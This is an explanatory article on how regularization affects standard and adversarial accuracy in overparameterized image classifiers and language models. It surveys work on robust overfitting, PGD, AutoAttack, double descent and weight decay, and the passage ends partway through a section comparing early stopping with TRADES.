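# Why regularization improves adversarial robustness in overparameterized neural networks when it barely changes standard accuracy

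## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Regularization is any measure that keeps a training procedure from fitting its data as closely as it could, such as penalizing large weights, stopping training early, or changing the data or labels. Statisticians have traditionally used it because a model that fits its training examples too closely tends to learn their noise as well as their real patterns, and then predicts badly on new examples. Large neural networks can usually fit every training example and still predict well, in which case regularization often adds little to their accuracy on ordinary test data.

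An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Regularization can make a large difference to accuracy on these inputs, even in very large networks where it barely changes standard accuracy.

In the introduction to *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021), Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues write that a growing number of experiments suggest regularization makes models more robust even when they have far more parameters than they need to fit their data, a setting in which "the benefits for the standard risk are negligible". They present this as background, not as one of their results, and cite one earlier work for it, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), which reports experiments on image classifiers. Their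 own paper mainly proves theorems about linear models. The claim therefore joins two rather different bodies of work, and "standard risk" does not mean quite the same thing in both.

### Standard risk and robust risk

Take a classifier f that gives each input x a label f(x), and let y be the true label. Standard risk is the probability of a mistake on a fresh, unaltered input:

standard risk = P( f(x) ≠ y )

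Robust risk is the probability that at least one permitted alteration of the input produces a mistake:

robust risk = P( f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ in Δ )

Here δ is the perturbation, a small change added to the input, and Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Standard error and robust error are the two risks estimated on a test set, and subtracting each from 1 gives standard accuracy and robust accuracy. Robust risk is never below standard risk because the attacker may always leave the input unchanged. Regression, where the output is a number, uses squared error instead of counting mistakes, so robust risk is the average of the largest squared error that any δ in Δ can cause.

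The definition makes sense only if the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. Donhauser and colleagues call such perturbations consistent, and in their linear models they enforce this with a formal condition on δ. With images, researchers keep Δ small. An ℓ∞ limit of size ε lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. An ℓ2 limit caps the length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

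Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to the range from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every value at once by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. CIFAR-10, the data set used in most of the experiments, contains 60,000 images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. An ℓ2 limit of 128/255 would let an attacker change one of those values by 128 levels, or all of them by a little over 2 levels each. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the limits at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 (ℓ∞) for the larger images of ImageNet.

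### Two classifiers that differ only under attack

Two models can have the same standard risk but very different robust risks, even if both are linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products to get a total, w·x, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the total's sign. The margin y(w·x), where y is the correct label, is positive when the output is correct.

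A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ). Under an ℓ∞ limit the attacker does most damage by moving every feature by the full ε, each in the direction that hurts. The changes then add up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm of w:

margin after attack = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived this effect in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and pointed out that it grows with the number of input features, even when the limit ε stays the same. Thousands of imperceptible changes to the input can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

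Suppose that inputs have five features, and that the last four sum to zero in all natural data. Classifier A uses only the first feature. Classifier B also gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the other four. Those four contributions cancel on natural inputs, so A and B compute the same total and cannot be distinguished on natural test data. Let nine of ten test inputs have margins from 0.95 down to 0.15 in steps of 0.1, let the tenth be misclassified with a margin of −0.05, and let the attacker have ε = 0.2.

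| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| ℓ1 norm | 1 | 3 |
| Standard accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Margin lost to the attack | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Robust accuracy | 80% | 40% |

An attacker can break the pattern that natural data follow, and B's extra weights matter only when that pattern is broken. The effect also depends on how the size of the attack is limited. An ℓ2 attack cuts the margin by ε times the ℓ2 norm of the weights, which is 1 for A and about 1.41 for B. At the same ε, classifier B would keep 70%.

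A classifier's robustness depends on the ℓ1 norm of its weights relative to its margins, not on the size of the weights alone. Halving all of B's weights halves both the margins and the damage an attack can do, so every answer stays the same, with or without an attack.

### Overparameterization, interpolation and regularization

A network is overparameterized when it has enough parameters to fit its training set completely. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this by training a network of about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the 50,000 training images and 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples with d features. For CIFAR-10,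 2n + d is about 103,000.

Fitting every training example is called interpolation. Networks that interpolate true labels often predict well on new data, which is commonly called "benign interpolation". In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue that this still lacks a full explanation. The usual answer, they say, is that training tends to find simple solutions, but no theorem yet connects that kind of simplicity to good prediction.

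Regularization gives up some of the fit. The explicit form adds a penalty to the training loss, so that training minimizes

loss(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the ℓ2 or ridge penalty, and under plain gradient descent it amounts to weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Early stopping has a similar effect without any penalty term, because it ends training before the fit is complete.

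Researchers disagree about which measures to call explicit and which implicit. Zhang and colleagues count early stopping as implicit and data augmentation (training on cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images) as explicit. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, object to calling data augmentation explicit. They reserve the term for techniques whose sole purpose is to restrict what the model can fit, which data augmentation does not do. The claim about robustness does not depend on who is right, since all of these measures can limit how closely the model fits the original training data.

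"Implicit" has another use that should be kept separate. An overparameterized model can fit the training data perfectly in many ways, and the training algorithm settles on one of them. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero weights finds the perfect fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm. This preference among interpolating solutions is an implicit bias, and the model still interpolates. The bias also limits what the five-feature example can prove. Gradient descent from zero would never reach classifier B, because natural data produce no gradient in the direction that separates B from A. An ℓ2 penalty would also favour A, but it isn't needed here. Donhauser and colleagues' theorems address why a penalty should improve a model when training already favours small weights.

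### Adversarial training and the PGD attack

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the original inputs. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, minimizes the loss on the worst permitted version of each input:

minimize over θ the sum over i of ( max over δ in Δ of loss( f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ ) )

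The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network as usual on the inputs the attack produces. The loss is normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. It is used instead of the error rate because it changes smoothly with the input, so the attacker can follow its gradient.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ limit it works as follows:

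1. Start from a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, which tells whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any change larger than ε back to ε.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

Rice and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Four steps in one direction can move a pixel from its original value to the limit, and the remaining steps let the attack adjust the perturbation. Training then updates the network's weights on the perturbed images and computes new perturbations for the next batch. Each update requires ten extra gradient computations.

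Interpolation is harder in this setting because the network must correctly classify every training image and all its permitted variants, or at least those the attack can find. Large networks can come close to this too.

### Why AutoAttack is the stricter test

An attack can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists, so any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can give an estimate that is much too high. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact value is intractable in general. The "robust error" that Rice and colleagues report is the error under PGD.

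*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two weaknesses in PGD. First, its step size is fixed, so the search can stall at a poor solution. Second, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability the network gives the true label approaches 1. The computed gradient can then round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions.

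Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any attack succeeds. On one published defence, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 79.67%, while the full set reduced it to 40.22%. That is an extreme case, but the accuracy of Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network also fell, from a reported 58% to 53.42%.

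Comparisons under PGD alone can mislead because AutoAttack can lower accuracy more for some networks than for others. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports results for a variant of adversarial training that stops the attack on the training images early. Standard accuracy rose from 82.52% to 86.56%, and accuracy under ten-step PGD barely changed, from 53.58% to 53.22%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%. A difference of a point or two under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that a regularizer helps. AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), though many papers still report PGD figures beside it.

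### Two readings of "negligible"

The claim compares a benefit for robust risk with a negligible benefit for standard risk. But the standard risk of which network?

**Reading (a)** concerns an adversarially trained network. Researchers compare how much regularization changes its standard error and its robust error. Experiments on robust overfitting, the rise in robust test error late in adversarial training, fit this reading. Rice and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the robust error rose while the standard error barely changed, but on ImageNet both rose.

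**Reading (b)** concerns a network trained on ordinary data. The belief that large networks can do without regularization comes from this setting. Zhang and colleagues, whose networks had no adversarial training, concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good generalization. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reaches much the same conclusion from their figures.

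Ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ considerably even before regularization is added. Mądry and colleagues report 95.2% standard accuracy for a wide network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and 87.3% after adversarial training. Comparing regularization's effect on the robust error of an adversarially trained network with its effect on the standard error of an ordinary one changes both the test and the training method, so any difference could come from either. Reading (a) avoids this problem by applying both tests to the same network, but it has its own bias. Rice and colleagues compare the final model with the saved checkpoint that has the lowest robust error. This choice guarantees that early stopping looks good on robust error but gives no such guarantee for standard error.

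Donhauser and colleagues cover both readings. They train small neural networks on ordinary images of handwritten digits and attack them only at test time, and they also train linear regression on unperturbed data, so reading (b) applies to both. Their logistic regression uses adversarial training, so it falls under reading (a), and regularization lowered its standard risk as well as its robust risk.

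## How much does regularization improve standard accuracy in overparameterized networks?

For networks trained on ordinary data, experiments support the word "negligible" for some regularizers and data sets and contradict it for others.

### Switching the regularizers off

Zhang and colleagues took common image classifiers and turned their regularizers off, leaving the rest of the training unchanged. On CIFAR-10 they varied weight decay and random cropping, a form of data augmentation. Two of their convolutional networks, with 1.65 and 1.39 million parameters, reached these standard accuracies:

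| Network | Neither | Weight decay only | Random crops only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 86.03% | 89.31% | 89.05% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 77.36% | 79.66% | 81.22% |

Weight decay changed Inception's accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, raising it without random crops and lowering it with them. An accuracy near 89% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so the experiment detected no effect. Weight decay raised AlexNet's accuracy by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Random crops raised both networks' accuracy by 3.0 to 3.9 points, which is hard to call negligible. Crops alone cut Inception's error by a quarter, from 14.25% to 10.69%.

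Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization isn't necessary for good generalization because networks still did well without it. Inception, for example, reached 85.75% accuracy. Their conclusion is weaker than the claim that regularization has a negligible benefit, and they say that well-tuned regularizers can help.

All of their CIFAR-10 networks also classified at least 99.8% of the training images correctly, with or without weight decay. Weight decay at its usual strength does not stop a network from fitting the labels. The experiment therefore compares interpolating networks with each other, and cannot show what would happen if regularization prevented interpolation.

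The gains were much larger on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network reached 59.80% accuracy without regularizers, 67.18% with weight decay alone and 72.95% with augmentation alone. With augmentation, weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), it reached 77.84%, 18 points more than without regularizers. The network was large enough to count as overparameterized, since it fitted 99.53% of its training images when trained without regularization.

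### Augmentation in place of weight decay and dropout

If augmentation does most of the work, do weight decay and dropout still add anything to it? Hernández-García and König trained several networks with and without the pair, at three levels of augmentation. The light level flips images and shifts them by up to 10%. The heavier one also rotates, scales and shears them and changes their contrast and brightness. The table gives the change in standard accuracy, in percentage points, from adding weight decay and dropout together:

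| Network and data | No augmentation | Light | Heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | +1.88 | +0.30 | +0.13 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | +3.51 | +0.50 | −0.34 |
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | +5.51 | 0.00 | −0.47 |
| Wide ResNet, ImageNet | −6.62 | −0.96 | −2.48 |

On CIFAR-10, light augmentation alone raised the accuracy of the 36.5-million-parameter wide ResNet from 89.56% to 94.71%, roughly halving its error. This left little room for weight decay and dropout to improve accuracy further. In runs that all used dropout, adding weight decay changed the network's accuracy by −0.03, +0.25 and +0.02 percentage points at the three levels of augmentation.

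These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of weight decay and dropout, because the other training settings came from papers that had tuned them with both in use. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?*, a shorter early version of the study, Hernández-García and König (2018) observed that a higher learning rate worked better once they removed regularization and augmentation, but they did not retune the learning rate for the comparison.

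The ImageNet row is odd because Zhang and colleagues gained nearly 5 points on the same data set by adding weight decay and dropout to augmentation. Hernández-García and König used a different network, smaller images and only 20 passes through the data, which may be too few for a heavily regularized network to catch up. They did not test this.

They also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a tenth of the training images. Without augmentation, weight decay and dropout raised the wide ResNet's accuracy from 60.39% to 70.73%. With light augmentation, the same regularizers lowered it from 79.19% to 76.00%. The paper argues that explicit regularization works poorly with less data, but it mostly compares each network with its own accuracy on the full data set, which hides the ten-point gain.

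### Double descent

Classical statistical theory predicts that test error falls as a model grows, then rises as the model starts to fit noise. In many models the error later falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks where the model is only just able to fit its training set. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) asked in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* whether a well-chosen ℓ2 penalty removes this peak.

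Their main case is linear regression with d independent features of equal variance, n training examples, true weights β\* and label noise of variance σ². With penalty strength λ, the expected squared error on new data is

risk = σ² + E Σᵢ ( λ²‖β\*‖²/d + σ²γᵢ² ) / ( γᵢ² + λ )²

The γᵢ are the singular values of the training data, which measure how much the training inputs vary in each of d directions. The term with λ² is the error from shrinking the weights, and the term with σ²γᵢ² is the error from fitting noise. Without a penalty, each direction in which the inputs vary adds σ²/γᵢ² to the error, which is very large when they vary only slightly. Directions with only slight variation appear when n is close to d, and the model has to use them to fit the noise. When n is far below d, the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and not at all in the others, which each add ‖β\*‖²/d regardless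 of the penalty.

The best penalty is λ = dσ²/‖β\*‖². One of their examples has 500 features, σ = 0.5 and ‖β\*‖ = 1, so the best λ is 125 for any number of training examples. Evaluating the formula at three sizes gives approximately:

| Training examples | Risk without a penalty | Risk with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| 500 | infinite | 0.64 |
| 5,000 | 0.278 | 0.277 |

The penalty is essential at the peak but barely helps far from it on either side. In the overparameterized case, the row with 50 examples, it improves the risk by less than 1%. But a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.25, so neither the penalized nor the unpenalized model has learned much, and the small gain from the penalty doesn't mean that interpolation works well.

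Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for this kind of data, more examples or more features never raise the expected risk if the penalty is tuned each time. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. With little or no weight decay, the test error showed the peak. With the best weight decay for each width, it fell almost steadily as width increased, though no single strength was best for all widths. The proven result doesn't extend to every distribution. They construct a problem with two features and uneven noise in which a second training example makes even the best-tuned model slightly worse.

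So weight decay can matter a lot for standard accuracy when a network is barely large enough to fit its data. Networks much larger than that are different, and the equal-variance model cannot explain why they predict well.

### Benign overfitting and negative penalties

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy labels exactly but still predicts well. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, derive error bounds that depend on how variance is spread over the features, and identify when a small or even negative penalty is enough. Roughly, a few high-variance features have to contain the signal, and the model has to fit the noise using a very large number of low-variance ones.

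A small calculation shows how the weak features do this. Ridge regression can be solved through the dot products between training inputs, collected in the matrix XXᵀ:

(XXᵀ + λI) α = y, with weights w = Xᵀα

Adding 10,000 independent weak features, each with variance 0.01, increases the dot product of a training input with itself by about 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The dot product of two different inputs typically changes by only about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, because the positive and negative products mostly cancel. With few enough training examples, the weak features therefore add roughly 100 to the diagonal of XXᵀ and little elsewhere, much as a ridge penalty of 100 on the strong features would. The model fits the noise in each label mainly through that example's weak features, which hardly overlap with those of a new input.

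If the best total penalty is 60, the weak features already supply too much penalty, so the best explicit penalty is −40. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) describes a similar effect, in which noise acts as an extra ridge term that can be enough to regularize the problem.

In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) used simulations and real data sets with far more features than examples. They found that a positive penalty can fail to improve on the minimum-norm fit, and that the best penalty can be negative. They also proved that the best penalty is negative in a model where a few directions have much more variance than the rest.

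The best penalty is zero or negative only in some settings. With equal-variance features and noisy labels, Nakkiran and colleagues' formula always gives a positive best penalty. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) limits the zero or negative optimum to certain high-dimensional problems with a moderate signal-to-noise ratio. There is less evidence for neural networks, though *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) includes an example in which vanishing or negative regularization helps certain two-layer networks.

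Zhang and colleagues fitted linear models exactly to training data from two image datasets and found that regularization improved test accuracy on only one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the exact fit had a test error of 1.2%, and regularization did not lower it. On CIFAR-10, with features from a random convolutional network, an ℓ2 penalty lowered the test error from 17% to 15%.

### Weight decay as a change to the course of training

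In ridge regression, the penalty changes which solution is best. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) argue that weight decay in deep networks instead helps mainly by changing the path that training takes.

Researchers trained a residual network on sets of between 10,000 and 5 million CIFAR-like images, keeping the number of training steps fixed. On the smaller sets, which the network saw many times, weight decay lowered the test error even though the network still reached zero training error. In other runs, they varied the learning rate, the size of each training step. Some of these networks ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and so the same penalized loss, but had different test errors. If weight decay worked only through the penalized loss, they should have done equally well. The best results needed a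 large learning rate early in training.

According to D'Angelo and colleagues, a network that already classifies all its training images correctly can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by making its weights larger. Weight decay prevents this growth, so with a large learning rate the loss settles above zero. The gradients then stay noisy, because each batch of images still moves the weights in a somewhat different direction. They conjecture that this noise leads training towards networks whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the test error depended mainly on the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and was lowest when that product was near 0.005. The sensitivity fell steadily as the product rose, which fits the conjecture, but they do not prove it.

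Language models that see each text only once have almost no gap between training and test loss, so a regularizer has little to close. Weight decay still lowered the *training* loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model. D'Angelo and colleagues reproduced the whole loss curve without weight decay by adjusting the learning rate, although those runs needed higher numerical precision to stay stable.

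They conclude in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but soften this to "seldom" in the paper's last section. They do find that it improves standard accuracy, but they dispute the cause. If they are right, a gain from weight decay is not by itself evidence that fitting the training labels was harmful. They also put the improvement found by Zhang and colleagues at about 1–2% on ImageNet, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.4 points that weight decay added there without augmentation.

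### Strong weight decay when data are scarce

The clearest recent counterevidence comes from language models trained repeatedly on a small amount of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, expect such training to become more common because the computing power spent on pre-training grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. They limited models to 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained them for as many passes over them as was useful.

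With the customary weight decay of 0.1, too many passes over the training data or too many parameters made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after the learning rate and number of passes were tuned. When Kim and colleagues also tuned weight decay, every increase in size lowered the test loss. The best value was 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million and 3.2 for the two largest models. More overparameterized models thus needed more weight decay, which suggests that size does not make regularization unnecessary.

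The best loss fell from 3.75 to a projected 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The fitted curve gives about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters. A drop from 3.75 to 3.47 means that the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token rises by about a third. The usual recipe would have needed 2.09 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found an effect of similar size in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. With 100 million tokens and 257 million parameters, strong weight decay lowered the test loss from 3.88 to 3.42, though they also retuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They added a second regularizer, which also trains the model on text with randomly hidden tokens. Its extra gain was small but grew with model size, from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion.

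Two things limit the comparison with image classifiers. First, these results are measured in cross-entropy loss, which penalizes misplaced confidence even when the model's top prediction is right, so the gain in accuracy could be smaller. Second, text is harder to predict than the label of a photograph. Several words can often follow a given sentence, so a model that memorizes the one that did is partly memorizing noise. Weight decay also does not always help when data are limited. Kim and colleagues found no benefit when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

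### Where "negligible" is accurate

Weight decay and dropout barely change standard accuracy in a network that is far larger than CIFAR-10 requires and already trains on augmented images. In that setting, the wide ResNet gained 0.1 to 0.3 points, and Inception lost 0.3 points from weight decay. Smaller or older networks can still gain 1 to 2 points. Data augmentation has a larger effect, adding 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10. Regularization also makes a meaningful difference in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, in networks close to the double-descent peak, and in language models that reuse scarce text.

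Rice and colleagues found early stopping very effective against robust overfitting, so it is the most important regularizer to compare in standard training. In standard training on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues saw no potential benefit from it. On ImageNet without augmentation, the best checkpoint beat the final one by 3.4 points, or by 5.4 points with weight decay. They chose the best checkpoints by test accuracy, which can only favour early stopping, so the ImageNet gains are upper estimates. Even with this advantage, early stopping showed no benefit on CIFAR-10.

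## What happens when adversarial training is run to convergence instead of stopped early?

Early stopping can lower robust error by 8 percentage points in adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't make a large difference in ordinary training. Rice and colleagues, who coined the term "robust overfitting", found this by training networks long after their robust test error had reached its lowest point. In most of their runs, the standard test error did not rise along with the robust test error.

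### How the experiments worked

Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the experiments cover CIFAR-100, which has similar small images in 100 classes, and SVHN, which has photographed house-number digits. On all but ImageNet, Rice and colleagues trained and tested against ten-step PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 128/255 (ℓ2). Most of the networks were ResNet-18s, which have about 11 million parameters, but the main CIFAR-10 run with ℓ∞ attacks used a larger wide ResNet.

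Training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. The learning rate started at 0.1 (0.01 for SVHN) and fell by a factor of 10 at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

All the CIFAR and SVHN runs used weight decay of 0.0005, a common value in ordinary training. The code and training logs in the paper's public repository, *robust overfitting* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), show that the CIFAR-10 runs also randomly cropped and flipped the training images. The experiments therefore measure how much early stopping adds to weight decay and, on CIFAR-10, to data augmentation, rather than comparing regularized networks with unregularized ones.

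For ImageNet, the researchers continued training adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks that another group had released. They also repeated the CIFAR-10 runs with two other kinds of adversarial training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the ten attack steps with a single large one. TRADES trains on the original images and adds a penalty when a perturbation changes the network's output.

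### Robust and standard error at the best and final checkpoints

The table gives test errors in percent. "Final" is the average over the last five epochs. "Best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and the standard test error beside it comes from the same checkpoint.

| Data and training method | Limit | Robust, final | Robust, best | Standard, final | Standard, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
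| SVHN, PGD | ℓ∞ | 45.6 | 39.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| SVHN, PGD | ℓ2 | 26.4 | 25.2 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | ℓ∞ | 51.4 | 43.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | ℓ2 | 31.1 | 28.4 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | ℓ∞ | 59.8 | 53.7 | 12.4 | 13.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | ℓ2 | 31.6 | 29.2 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | ℓ∞ | 50.6 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | ℓ2 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 33.9 | 15.7 |
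| CIFAR-100, PGD | ℓ∞ | 78.6 | 71.9 | 45.9 | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | ℓ2 | 62.5 | 56.8 | 39.9 | 37.5 |
| ImageNet, PGD | ℓ∞ | 85.5 | 62.7 | 50.5 | 37.0 |
| ImageNet, PGD | ℓ2 | 94.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 40.1 |

In the main CIFAR-10 run, the best checkpoint classifies about 820 more of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack than the final one, and about 50 fewer without an attack. Eight of the twelve runs follow this pattern, with early stopping lowering robust error by 1.2 to 8.2 points and raising standard error by 0.2 to 1.4 points. "Negligible" therefore slightly understates the loss of standard accuracy in these runs.

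The size of the effect varies a good deal. PGD training with the ℓ2 limit loses 1.2 points of robust accuracy on SVHN and 2.7 on CIFAR-10 by the end of training, compared with 6.6 and 8.2 with the ℓ∞ limit.

A log in the *robust overfitting* repository shows how the two errors separate. In this run, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with ℓ∞ attacks, and the learning rate dropped once, at epoch 60. The errors are again in percent:

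| | Epoch 58 | Epoch 64 | Epoch 109 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust error, training images | 54.0 | 43.7 | 36.1 |
| Robust error, test images | 53.1 | 47.4 | 51.9 |
| Standard error, training images | 23.6 | 15.2 | 6.4 |
| Standard error, test images | 25.2 | 18.9 | 16.7 |

Lowering the learning rate at first reduces error on both training and test images, with or without attacks. After epoch 64, the error on attacked test images rises while the other three errors keep falling. By the end of training, this rise has erased most of the improvement that followed the learning rate drop.

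The network was also far from interpolating its training data when its robustness began to fall. It still misclassified 44% of the attacked training images at epoch 64 and 36% at the end of training. An overparameterized network can therefore lose robustness long before it fits its training set perfectly.

### The runs in which standard error also improved

Four rows of the large table do not fit the claim, because the best checkpoint also has clearly lower standard error. Some of these rows are stronger evidence against the claim than others.

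The CIFAR-100 run with ℓ2 attacks is the most convincing exception, because nothing about its setup was unusual and its errors varied little over the last five epochs. Early stopping lowered robust error by 5.7 points and standard error by 2.4. Robustness still improved more, but the improvement in standard error was not negligible.

The TRADES run with ℓ2 attacks shows the opposite of the claim, with a gain of 18.2 points in standard error and 4.6 in robust error. However, its best robust error of 53.6% is almost twice the 28.4% that plain PGD training reached under the same limit. Rice and colleagues found no recommended ℓ2 settings for TRADES, so they reused the attack settings from their PGD runs. The training probably did not work properly, so the result is weak evidence about early stopping in a well-tuned network.

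The largest changes were on ImageNet. With ℓ∞ attacks, the robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% and the standard error from 37.0% to 50.5%. These figures are averages, and the errors were unstable. Over the last five epochs, the standard error had a standard deviation of 14.3 points and the robust error 8.9, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet networks had also started from someone else's checkpoints, and there were no logs of the ℓ∞ network's earlier training. Continued training first lowered that network's robust error from 66.4% to 62.7%, before it rose to 85.5%.

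The ImageNet results confirm that training for too long can ruin a robust network, but they don't show the contrast between robust and standard error. They are also hard to compare with other work because the paper gives the ℓ2 limit as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The training script uses 3, which equals 765/255, so 76/255 looks like a misprint.

### Does the choice of checkpoint create the effect?

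Choosing checkpoints by robust error biases the comparison with standard error in favour of robust error. The researchers also chose checkpoints using the test set, which makes the chosen checkpoint's test error look too low.

Rice and colleagues checked how much choosing the checkpoint on the test set exaggerates the benefit of early stopping. They held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a ResNet-18 on the rest, and chose the checkpoint that did best on the held-out images. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The exaggeration was therefore about 0.2 points, which is small compared with a gap of several points. This result comes from a single run, but robust error keeps rising for most of the remaining training, so a small validation set can easily detect the rise.

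The paper does not address the bias towards robust error, but the logs in *robust overfitting* can be used to find the best epoch for each measure separately. The table gives the results for two ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10. Run A is the 110-epoch run described above. In run B, the learning rate dropped to 0.008 at epoch 100 and training ended after 150 epochs.

| | Lowest | Average of last five epochs | Gain from stopping |
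|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, robust error | 47.4 | 50.8 | 3.5 |
| Run A, standard error | 16.7 | 17.7 | 1.0 |
| Run B, robust error | 46.1 | 51.0 | 4.9 |
| Run B, standard error | 15.8 | 16.7 | 0.9 |

The contrast is smaller but still present. The gain of about one point in standard error is mostly noise. Standard error fluctuates by about a point between epochs, so the lowest of many values will be below the average even if there is no trend. In run A, the lowest standard error came in the last epoch, so a researcher who selected by standard accuracy would not have stopped early.

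The standard deviations Rice and colleagues report measure variation between the last epochs of one run, so they don't show how much the gap would vary between networks trained separately. They also measured the gap only with PGD. Croce and Hein later tested the released CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, but that was the best checkpoint, so the test confirms the robustness of the early-stopped network and not the size of the later decline.

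### Early stopping compared with a better algorithm

The effect is so large that it has confused comparisons between training methods. Researchers had regarded TRADES as a substantial advance over PGD training because of its reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues trained the same type of network with plain PGD training, stopped it early, and measured a robust error of 42.3% with the attack settings used for TRADES.

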